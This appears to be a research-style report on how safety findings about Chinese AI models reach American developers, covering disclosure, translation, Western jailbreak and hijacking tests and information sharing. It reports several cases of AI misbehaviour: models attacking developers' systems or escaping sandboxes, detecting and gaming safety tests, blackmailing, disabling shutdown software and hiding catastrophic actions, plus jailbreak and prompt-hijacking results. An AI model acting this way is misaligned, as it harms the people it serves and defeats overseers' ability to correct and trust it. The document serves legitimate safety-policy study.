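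This news travelled quickly. On December 4, a Russian security site published Antipov (2026), *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* ("China's MiniMax created an AI so dangerous that it attacked its own developers"). An American developer would want to know whether anyone had told M4 to attack, which isn't clear from Ma's summary. If MiniMax staff had asked M4 to attack the company's systems as a test of skill, the result is about capability, and the sensible response is to limit access and fix the systems. If M4 did it while working on some other task, as OpenAI's agents did in July, something may be wrong with the training.

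American developers had less than a week to respond before Ma's article appeared, so their silence means little. Even with more time, they could not have checked the finding, because only Chinese institutions had access to the full abilities, much as China had lacked access to Mythos.

### What open weights reveal

Open weights partly make up for the lack of disclosure. In June 2026 Neo Research, an independent lab, found that Chinese models could tell when they were being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

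This is close to the hidden behaviour imagined at the start, and nobody had to wait for Moonshot or DeepSeek to announce it. Other outsiders have also examined models independently. In *Security Stress Test*, the American non-profit FAR.AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards were brittle. Pan and colleagues chose Llama and Qwen partly because they could run the entire model on their own machines and record everything it did.

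Anyone who relied on open weights would not have learned of the ROME incident. The downloaded model would already have been through safety training, and it would have come without the firewall alerts or any record of the mining. If a different model was responsible, even a perfect examination of ROME would have found nothing. Outsiders' only evidence of the incident was a few paragraphs that the team could easily have left out.

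Outsiders also cannot examine unreleased models. They know about MIM only because MiniMax chose to write about it. A dangerous behaviour may appear in an internal model months before a related model is released. By the time of that release, the developer may have suppressed the behaviour, or only taught the model not to show it in tests.

### When the weights come late or not at all

Chinese companies became more careful about releasing weights during 2026, though not always for safety reasons. MiniMax kept its M2.7 model closed in March, which CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) treats as a commercial decision. Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reports that by July, policy analysts were warning that Beijing might tighten its rules on open weights. But the heads of Chinese labs said the government had not pressed them to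 close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

By the autumn, some Chinese developers were explicitly citing safety as a reason to limit their releases. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in stages, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. In early December, DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

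A delay of a few weeks in releasing a model's weights would matter little to American testers. If Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, a fault found a few weeks later is nearly as useful. The delay could even help if the developer uses it to test the model and publishes the results. Testers would lose more if the weights were never released, because outsiders could then test the model only through the company's own service. Filters there may hide how the model would behave without them, and the company can cut off testers it dislikes.

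Weakened public versions can also mislead outsiders about a lab's capabilities. If MiniMax releases the weights of the restricted M4, an American tester will measure weaker hacking skills than those of the version MiniMax keeps in-house. The tester could check whether further training restores the missing skills, but might still conclude that MiniMax is further behind than it is. CAISI estimates the Chinese lag from models that outsiders can use, so its estimates would become less reliable too. Chinese testers face the same problem, since American labs also have stronger models than the ones they sell.

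As Chinese weights become harder to get, American developers will depend more on what Chinese companies choose to publish. Disclosure has improved somewhat since SemiAnalysis stopped counting in September. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model that includes independent evaluations of severe risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. American developers could learn more from these documents than from downloading the weights, provided that the companies report incidents as well as scores and Chinese secrecy rules let them.

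## Who outside China reads Chinese-language AI safety research?

Few people outside China seem to read Chinese-language writing on AI safety regularly, and those who do are mostly policy specialists, not engineers. Chinese machine-learning researchers publish most of their papers in English, so this matters less for research than one might expect. The material that appears mainly in Chinese consists of standards, regulators' notices, think-tank analysis and companies' accounts of their own practices.

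### What appears in which language

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes an English newsletter on Chinese AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers the first three months of that year and describes seven technical papers, all in English, from institutions such as Tsinghua University and Alibaba's research academy. For one paper, researchers ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 leading models and found that many models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them. An American developer could have read that paper on the day it came out. The rest of the issue draws largely on Chinese texts, including draft standards, an essay from a think tank close to the national security authorities, and four commentaries in a cybersecurity journal.

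Readers outside China sometimes get an official English translation of an important document but not the Chinese commentary that explains it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) discusses a national AI safety framework that was released in September 2025 with an official English translation. An explainer by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, appeared in Chinese. Hong thought the discussion of extreme risks was one of the framework's most important updates.

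Company practices can be even harder to find. A Chinese law firm's digest, Merits & Tree (2026), reproduces a notice from the internet regulator about a campaign against unregistered models, unlabelled AI content and similar offences. Near the end, the regulator mentions, in one clause each, that DeepSeek has built anomaly detection into its data collection and preprocessing, and that MiniMax blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software. An American researcher who wanted to know how DeepSeek guards against poisoned training data would probably never think to look there.

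The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions presented as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its website was only in English when DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) appeared, days before the association's launch. Chinese institutions partly choose what foreigners can read without translation.

### The commitments page

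In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drafted by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, asked them to report by March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments. In July 2025, CnAISDA launched an expanded version at a conference in Shanghai, and CAICT and AIIA opened a web page with the signatories' reports. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reported in English that the page listed 22 signatories and 43 short summaries of practices, which Concordia AI found "relatively generic". CAICT added in its own Chinese-language report of January 2026 that 18 of the companies had contributed, on subjects such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and emergency response.

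AI Frontiers' English-language article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments." A reader publicly called the article highly misleading, saying that the second round was only AIIA's plan for follow-up work, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was implementing the first round.

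The expanded text, which the Chinese security site Secrss reprinted as *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), mostly supports the reader. CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, launched it. It lists no company as a signatory, so DeepSeek's absence meant nothing. The reader was less accurate in calling it a work plan, because it consists of seven commitments, including a new one on international cooperation. It is harder to tell from CAICT's account whether DeepSeek was among the 18 companies that reported, because the account gives the number but not the names.

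The expanded text was available in Chinese and English side by side, and the article's writers knew CnAISDA well enough to have published a longer paper on it, so better translation would not have prevented this mistake. They apparently overlooked who had been asked to sign. An American developer who relied on the article could have concluded that DeepSeek had abandoned its promises, and might have been less willing to contact it or believe a warning from it.

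### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English speakers in AI usually use "safety" for harm that a model might cause and "security" for protecting systems from attackers. A translator has to choose one or use both.

| Chinese | Where it appears | English version |
|---|---|---|
| 国家安全 | General use | National security |
| 网络安全 | General use | Cybersecurity |
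| 人工智能安全承诺 | Title of the 2024 commitments | AI Safety Commitments |
| 中国人工智能安全承诺框架 | Title of the 2025 version | China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework |
| 安全团队 | First commitment | "Safety teams" in 2024, "security and safety teams" in 2025 |

Concordia AI found that the first five commitments had not changed between the two versions, but someone comparing the English texts could easily think the companies had promised in 2025 to add security staff. The 2024 text also commits companies to assessing "security risks" that include bias, discrimination and uncontrollable behaviour in AI agents. Few English-speaking engineers would call bias a security risk, or look for a promise about uncontrollable agents under that heading.

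Readers outside China disagree about how much political control the word "safety" covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a strong similarity between the Chinese commitments and those that AI companies from several countries had made in Seoul. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading. It points to a Chinese standard that lists 31 safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A related set of sample questions covers subjects such as Taiwan's democratization. Ten of the 17 signatories of the Chinese commitments had contributed to the standard, so when a company promises red-teaming, it may partly mean checking that its model gives approved answers about Taiwan.

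China Media Project is right that a foreign reader can't take the word "safety" in these documents at face value. But its evidence does not show that the companies test only for political content, and it acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international ones. CAICT's January report uses *anquan* for poisoned data, models that resist being shut down, and a tool for running models locally that leaves a port open to the internet. If a Chinese company announces that its new model has passed *anquan* testing, an American developer needs to find out which tests the company ran before drawing any conclusion.

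### What citations reveal about attention

In 2019 Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, observed that most Chinese researchers could read English and that major Western research was immediately translated into Chinese, while "the reverse is not true" (The China Project, *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence*, 2019). The CAICT report, written for Chinese industry, is a recent example. It describes Claude Opus 4's blackmail in tests and an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and its footnotes link to English sources. A comparable American industry report is unlikely to have footnotes to Chinese standards.

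Citation data also suggest that American researchers neglect Chinese work, but language can explain only part of this. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examined papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2012 and 2021. Papers from Chinese institutions made up 34 percent of the dataset but received only 9 percent of American citations. American papers made up 60 percent of the dataset and received 34 percent of Chinese citations. The papers were in English and had passed the same review process.

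The sample has serious gaps. Zhao and colleagues removed large multinational companies, including Google and Alibaba, because they could not tell which office an author worked in. After this and other exclusions, some for missing author information, 1,792 of the 9,460 papers remained. They also note that the older work these papers cited was less likely to be Chinese, which would exaggerate the imbalance.

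A much larger study, *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in 39 million publications from all sciences between 2000 and 2022. After adjusting for how much each place publishes, it found that American papers had almost no tendency to cite Chinese work, while Chinese papers cited American work far more. Other countries' preference for citing Chinese research had risen but was still negative.

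*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) covers nearly two million AI papers published up to 2021, and finds that China now challenges the United States and the European Union in total citations from abroad. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese AI papers got half or fewer of their citations from other countries, while American papers got more than half. Both findings can be true, because a country that publishes a great many papers can collect many foreign citations even if foreigners cite each paper less than they might. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) finds that Chinese researchers' preference for citing domestic work is falling and is no stronger than that of other major producers, although some people blame it for China's lower share of foreign citations.

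None of these studies separates safety research from other research. Citations also measure readership only roughly, since an engineer may change a training run because of a paper and never cite it. A survey asking safety researchers at American labs what Chinese material they had read in the past month would be more useful, but nobody appears to have published one.

Western reviews of AI companies provide little evidence about the effect of language. DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey on safety practices, but neither did Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Z.ai, which is also Chinese, did answer it.

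### Who translates, and what they miss

Concordia AI offers the most regular coverage, through its newsletter *AI Safety in China*. One issue in early 2025 covered three months and came out late because the staff were busy with a summit in Paris and other research. The pace was much faster in autumn 2026, when the newsletter's list of issues shows four briefs between September 10 and October 29. One of them covers how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking, which American developers would want to read about. Reward hacking happens when an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

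The newsletter also reports test results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a state-affiliated think tank's finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. But two people, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, wrote most of the recent briefs, and a brief can give only a few lines to each development. Concordia AI also works in the field it covers. For example, it helped Shanghai AI Lab write a framework for managing severe AI risks. Such involvement probably gives it better access, but may also affect how it assesses its partners' work.

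ChinAI depends even more on one person. Ding translates "(sometimes) weekly", and his readers vote on what. They chose CAICT's research report on AI safety governance, although Ding had hoped for an article about people who resist AI. ChinAI then published the first half of a slide version and asked for volunteers to help with the full report. Readers would be unlikely to vote for a technical notice about one flaw in one model.

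DigiChina, a Stanford project, explains institutions and terminology. Its article on CnAISDA, published before the association held its launch, identified the member organisations and warned readers about the term *anquan*. DigiChina is useful for working out who is speaking and with what authority, but an engineer would seldom find test results there.

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, stores full texts in English. Its copy of AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd." and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology Co., Ltd." Someone who searched the text for "DeepSeek" or "MiniMax" would find nothing and might conclude that neither company had signed. AGORA also marks the voluntary commitments as "enacted", so readers could mistake them for law. It labels its copy as unofficial and the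 summary as not yet checked by a second editor.

### Has machine translation removed the barrier?

Machine translation has made it much easier to get a readable text. Jeff Ding told 80,000 Hours years ago, in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, that it was getting "really, really good" and could support a larger translation effort. *AI's Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers* describes a further surge in accuracy since then. An American developer can now use its own model to translate a Chinese standard in a few minutes, so it can no longer blame the language for not reading a document it knows about.

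A developer still has to know the document exists. Even a report in English can go unnoticed for weeks, as the ROME paper did. Translation tools exist, but someone has to choose which papers to translate. Geologists have a similar problem, and *Lost in non-translation* asks experts to identify important papers in other languages so that AI can help bring them into the English literature.

A translation also doesn't show where a document ranks in the Chinese system. A professor's proposal and a regulator's framework can look equally official in English. Ng's *AI Policy in China* divides Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, academics debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on actual policy. Sheehan and Singer had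 to use other clues to judge the 2025 framework. It was not binding, but the committee behind it had produced a draft plan for technical standards only four months after the first version. Its release during a domestic cybersecurity week, rather than at the United Nations a week later, suggested that the main audience was Chinese.

AI could help developers notice Chinese findings as well as translate them. A developer could have an agent read everything that CAICT, the standards committees and Chinese companies publish each day, and flag any new flaw, test result or remedy. This would cost little and would probably catch things that two newsletter writers miss. Someone would still have to choose the sources, tell the agent that "DeepQuest" means DeepSeek, and decide which engineer should see the result. No American developer appears to have announced such a system, though a developer could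 easily be running one privately.

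## How did Chinese developers respond to Western safety tests of their models?

DeepSeek's models were still easy to jailbreak more than a year after foreign researchers publicised the problem. Z.ai and Moonshot became more cautious within weeks or months of a government test, though both had other reasons to. These cases are the closest thing to an experiment on whether foreign warnings change what Chinese developers do, because an outsider publishes a measurement of a fault, the developer trains another model, and anyone can then measure the fault again. Unfortunately, Western testers have published many measurements but seldom repeated one on the developer's next model.

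The first tests came almost as soon as DeepSeek became famous. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) on DeepSeek-R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025).

### CAISI's 2025 test of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a much broader evaluation. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models: R1, the updated R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. The American comparison models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

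Two sets of tests dealt with security. In the hijacking tests, which ran in a simulation, agents that obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. In the jailbreaking tests, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. The phishing figures below come from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

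| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying an attacker's hidden instructions | 12 times more likely (R1-0528) | Average of the frontier models tested |
| Sending phishing emails when attacked | 48% of attempts (V3.1) | None (leading model) |
| Answering malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Repeating misleading Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Reference models |
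| Cost of similar performance | V3.1 | 35% less (one model) |

CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, even though V3.1 was newer and more capable. So DeepSeek's models had not been getting steadily more secure before the report, and any large improvement afterwards would have been easy to notice.

CAISI's announcement does not mention any contact with DeepSeek before publication or any reply from the company. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service. CAISI therefore had no practical need to ask the company for access.

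### Did later DeepSeek models do better?

DeepSeek had about seven months to respond to the two security problems CAISI stressed in autumn 2025, hijacking and jailbreaks, before CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But CAISI's published results covered only the new model's capability and cost, not either security problem.

FAR.AI filled part of the gap ten days later with *Security Stress Test*. The researchers reported that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, including requests about chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But with three kinds of attack, they got past the safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts. One was a jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2, that someone had posted on social media. It worked on V4 Pro unchanged and took about 15 minutes to use.

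The three jailbreaking tests used different prompts, so their scores of 100 percent, 94 percent and 98 to 100 percent do not form a trend, but they give no sign that DeepSeek had become better at resisting jailbreaks. The reused jailbreak is the strongest evidence, because the same attack was used on successive models. FAR.AI also ran its tests through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter without retraining the model.

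DeepSeek may not have seen the social media post, which was hardly a proper warning. It may also have decided that resisting jailbreaks was a poor use of effort for an open-weight model. In its later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI points out that people who run such a model themselves can remove its refusals altogether. A developer that accepts this might reasonably work on other things.

Hijacking is a fairer test of whether DeepSeek acted on the findings, because the victim is the company's own customer, who has good reason to want the fault fixed. In July 2026, CAISI included DeepSeek V4 in its hijacking tests as a comparison for GLM-5.2, and found that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust. But CAISI used HijackEval, a new private benchmark, so the results can't be compared with the 2025 figure to show whether DeepSeek had improved.

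The best evidence of improvement comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, which ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including blackmail scenarios and access to dangerous tools. Anthropic had found DeepSeek-R1 willing to blackmail an executive in 2025, so this is at least the kind of change one would hope to see after a foreign warning. But the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

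DeepSeek gave Fangcun no funding or special access and did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the results. One unanswered request is weak evidence, but it suggests that DeepSeek's silence towards foreign testers may not be entirely because they are foreign. DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside test of V4 Pro, but it covered loss of human control, not the problem FAR.AI reported.

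### The safety material in the Nature paper

DeepSeek published its own safety results two weeks before CAISI's 2025 report. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes how the company trained R1. The supplement includes tables on R1's general safety, behaviour in more specific scenarios and resistance to jailbreaks. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), DeepSeek used both standard benchmarks and its own tests, and found open-source models particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks.

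The paper appeared on September 17, so CAISI's report can't have prompted it. The jailbreak tests of early 2025 might have, since they concerned the same model and weakness and had been public for more than seven months. But nothing in the public record establishes that they did, and the evidence for another cause is better.

Nature sent the manuscript to referees, including Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face. DeepSeek responded to their comments by adding clarifications about the training data and the model's safety, according to the journal's news report, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*. The company's researchers also addressed the much more sensitive subject of distillation, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to the version of the report published by Scientific American (2025).

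Nature's peer review is the clearest documented case of outside criticism changing what DeepSeek disclosed about safety. It probably helped that the referees sent their comments to the model's developers before publication, and that the developers had to respond if they wanted the paper in Nature. Judging by its announcement, CAISI gave DeepSeek no comparable chance to reply to its evaluation and no reward for doing so.

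Peer review changed the description of R1, which had been on the market since January, but did not necessarily make any later model safer. In Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that all of it was static, whereas real attackers keep looking for new ways in. Eight months later, an old jailbreak worked on V4 Pro. This suggests a further problem, because DeepSeek released the model with a known jailbreak despite knowing how to test for jailbreaks and having published its results.

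### Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba

In December 2025, CAISI assessed the capability, censorship and popularity of Kimi K2 Thinking in its first separate report on a Moonshot model. It found heavy censorship in Chinese and little in English, Spanish or Arabic. The report would have been of little use to Moonshot's safety staff because it included no results on hijacking or jailbreaks.

The second report was much more relevant and better timed. On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry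 out offensive operations.

Moonshot still had a few days to postpone releasing the weights, but there is no public sign that the assessment led it to do so. The results may even have reassured the company, because K3 was well behind the American models and did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, looks more like a response, because the company reduced the model's hacking ability. For a model with open weights, this lasts better than training it to refuse, since a user who removes the refusals gets only the abilities the model still has. But Thorbecke mentions several pressures on Chinese companies at the time, including the debate abroad and Beijing's plans for AI legislation. Without Moonshot's own account of the decision, nobody can tell how much the July test contributed. It is also unclear how much the changes would lower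 K3.1 Pro's score on the same simulated network.

CAISI (2026) published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after Z.ai released the model's weights. CAISI noted that Z.ai had not published its own hacking scores for the model.

Four weeks later, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and published its scores on hacking tests. According to Baptista and Chen, these included 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, one of the tests CAISI had used on GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls.

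The new model's ability explains both changes nearly as well as CAISI's influence does. GLM-5.2 had scored between 21 and 24 percent on ExploitBench in government tests, and GLM-5.3 scored roughly twice as high, allowing for different test set-ups. A company with a model that strong has reason to boast and to worry, whether or not a foreign agency has written about its predecessor. Z.ai also did not need CAISI to find ExploitBench, which is public and comes from Carnegie Mellon University. A higher hacking score doesn't show whether the model had become more willing to refuse. The more revealing comparison is how often GLM-5.3 refuses the ten exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 never declined.

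GLM-5.2 may have benefited from earlier warnings about DeepSeek. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, choosing the most effective one for each scenario, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results would be expected if Z.ai had trained its model against the known attacks, as any competent developer could after reading what happened to DeepSeek. But nothing the company has said about its training confirms this.

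Western testers have given Alibaba little attention considering how many people use Qwen. The publications list of CAISI, NIST's AI centre, has items on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai models but no separate evaluation of Qwen. The December 2025 report includes a Qwen model as a comparison on censorship. In another study, CAISI checked whether models cheated on a hacking test by finding the answers online. GPT-5 did so three times and o3 once, while Alibaba's QwQ and the two DeepSeek models never did. The Fudan self-replication study examined Qwen2.5 much more closely, but Fudan is in Shanghai, so the study can't show how Alibaba would respond to a warning from abroad.

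### Safety findings among commercial and political ones

A Chinese engineer reading CAISI's 2025 announcement would have come to a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before the security results. Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The key findings covered cost, adoption and the repetition of Communist Party narratives as well as hijacking. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes an American reaction that also combined security with politics, citing both how easily the models could be subverted and how often they repeated the party's line.

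Some Americans considered the report an attack. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and emphasised that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware. He is right that the announcement promoted American products, which gives DeepSeek a reason to resent the report. But the hijacking and jailbreaking results do not depend on backdoors, and DeepSeek should still take them seriously, because an agent that obeys an attacker's email is dangerous even if its developer is honest.

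Later American documents link testing to exclusion more explicitly. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had paid to remove from American networks. Only one of the committee's five findings mainly concerned the models' behaviour and security. The others covered their use in America, their price and performance, distillation, and Chinese state strategy. A developer that expects a bad test result to support a ban will treat the result as a legal problem.

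The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, covering risks including jailbreaks and hijacking. Chinese developers could make good use of results that fast. But the think tank also wanted allies to act together against the spread of Chinese AI. The Chinese magazine 文化纵横 (2026) published a translation, with an introduction that called the supposed security threats ultimately a way of lobbying for the suppression of China.

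Official exchanges on other subjects add to the suspicion. China's foreign ministry called September's distillation accusations smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Statements from American competitors add to it too. Three days after GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such cybersecurity skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He may well be right, but his company sells closed models that compete with open ones.

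CAISI can reasonably defend covering security, price and censorship in one report. It writes for the American government and for companies choosing a model, and the president's AI plan requires it to study foreign models' capabilities, adoption, security flaws and political influence. Someone building a customer service agent wants to know about price and censorship. Splitting the report by subject would have made the same results harder for these readers to find.

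CAISI also took some care to be fair in its technical work. For V4 Pro, it fixed its benchmarks in advance so it could not pick ones on which the model did badly, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check for errors in its set-up. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests; without it, the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower.

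One of CAISI's choices favours American models in the security results. In the 2026 tests of hijacking and safeguards, CAISI left on the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic add to their services, but gave the downloaded Chinese models no extra filters. CAISI says this matches what users get when they call an American service or run a Chinese model themselves. That comparison is useful to a buyer, but an engineer at Z.ai would want to see the model tested with and without the company's own filters, to find out whether the weakness remains when they are on.

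The 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were also more technical in tone, and none included the censorship tests. The centre's mandate remains mixed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page under the centre's new name, lists evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards among its duties.

### How American developers hear from testers

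OpenAI and Anthropic have a working relationship with the same testers. For its 2026 capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters switched off. The public can't get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed the companies' help. CAISI also makes voluntary agreements with developers. American and British testers have also examined an American model before its release, when its developer could still change it. Several frontier developers joined CAISI, UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan in research on hijacking, the fault CAISI had criticised DeepSeek for.

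American developers cooperate with testers they know, under terms they have agreed to, so they can learn of a flaw privately, ask how the testers found it and perhaps fix it before it becomes public. No Chinese developer is known to have such terms with CAISI. American developers are not necessarily more open-minded, since OpenAI gave no sign of having considered Fudan's self-replication result.

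### What would make a test report useful to its subject

A developer needs test results while it can still act on them. UK AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3 that outsiders can test a model through its hosted version before the weights are released, but four days is too short to retrain anything. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days after the date on the finished version. By then the weights had been public for weeks, so private notice could have helped only Z.ai's own service and its next model. FAR.AI's general policy is to tell developers about flaws they can patch and to publish the rest. A flaw in a DeepSeek model may fit both categories, because the company can filter its own service but can't recall the weights.

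An engineer also needs to be able to reproduce the fault. CAISI has good reason to keep HijackEval private, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. But a score on a secret test shows Z.ai only that something is wrong. The tester could keep most of the benchmark secret and still send the developer a few failed runs, with the attacks that worked and the exact settings. FAR.AI's result on the old jailbreak is easier to reproduce, because anyone at DeepSeek who found the original post could quickly repeat the test.

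The most useful reports also include what makes the fault better or worse. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash disabled its shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when it was only warned that shutdown was coming. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. A company running the model could add such an instruction the same day, and DeepSeek could investigate why the model needed it.

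The safety results would be easier to use in a separate document that is sent to a named person, doesn't mention a cabinet secretary on the first page, and leaves space for the developer's answer. Price comparisons and political questions could go in another document. When a tester replaces a benchmark, it should also run the old one on the next model. CAISI did not rerun its 2025 hijacking test on DeepSeek V4. Doing so would have taken little effort and shown whether resistance to hijacking had improved since the warning.

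## Can industry safety bodies exchange findings?

No industry body appears to pass safety findings between American and Chinese developers. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an American non-profit, runs an exchange among six American companies, some of which also use it to catch Chinese rivals copying their models. China has several organisations that could take part in an exchange. CAICT, the state research academy that tests Chinese models, has a role in each.

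### How the American exchange works

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but xAI and Nvidia had not as of June 2026. The members fund the FMF and sit on its board.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, so a company that finds a fault can still withhold it. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an exchange limited to member firms and three categories of information.

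| Category | The FMF's examples | A 2026 case that would probably fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | The old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces | Accounts that seem to be distilling a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Hacking, help with weapons, model autonomy | MiniMax's M4 escaping a sandbox |

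The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways a member may use information it receives. These include writing new tests, improving its monitoring, looking for the same weakness in its own systems, and creating training data to close a known safety gap. Every use must serve safety or security. That limit is probably hard to enforce, because some safety training also makes a model more useful, and the company that sent the information can't observe the recipient's training.

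In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reports that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and details of security flaws. The FMF credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't describe any of them, so it is hard to judge how much the agreement has achieved.

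If the San Francisco lab in the opening example, whose model hides a dangerous behaviour from tests, belonged to the FMF, it could share the finding through this channel within days, because the agreement covers weaknesses that compromise a model's safety. If it did, Google and Meta could check their own models long before any paper appeared, but DeepSeek would have to wait for the paper.

The channel is also meant for near misses. In its May 2026 brief, the FMF argued that voluntary sharing works better than formal incident reports for early warning signs. About two weeks later, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the improvised message board that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI told the other members about it before July.

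### Would DeepSeek qualify for membership?

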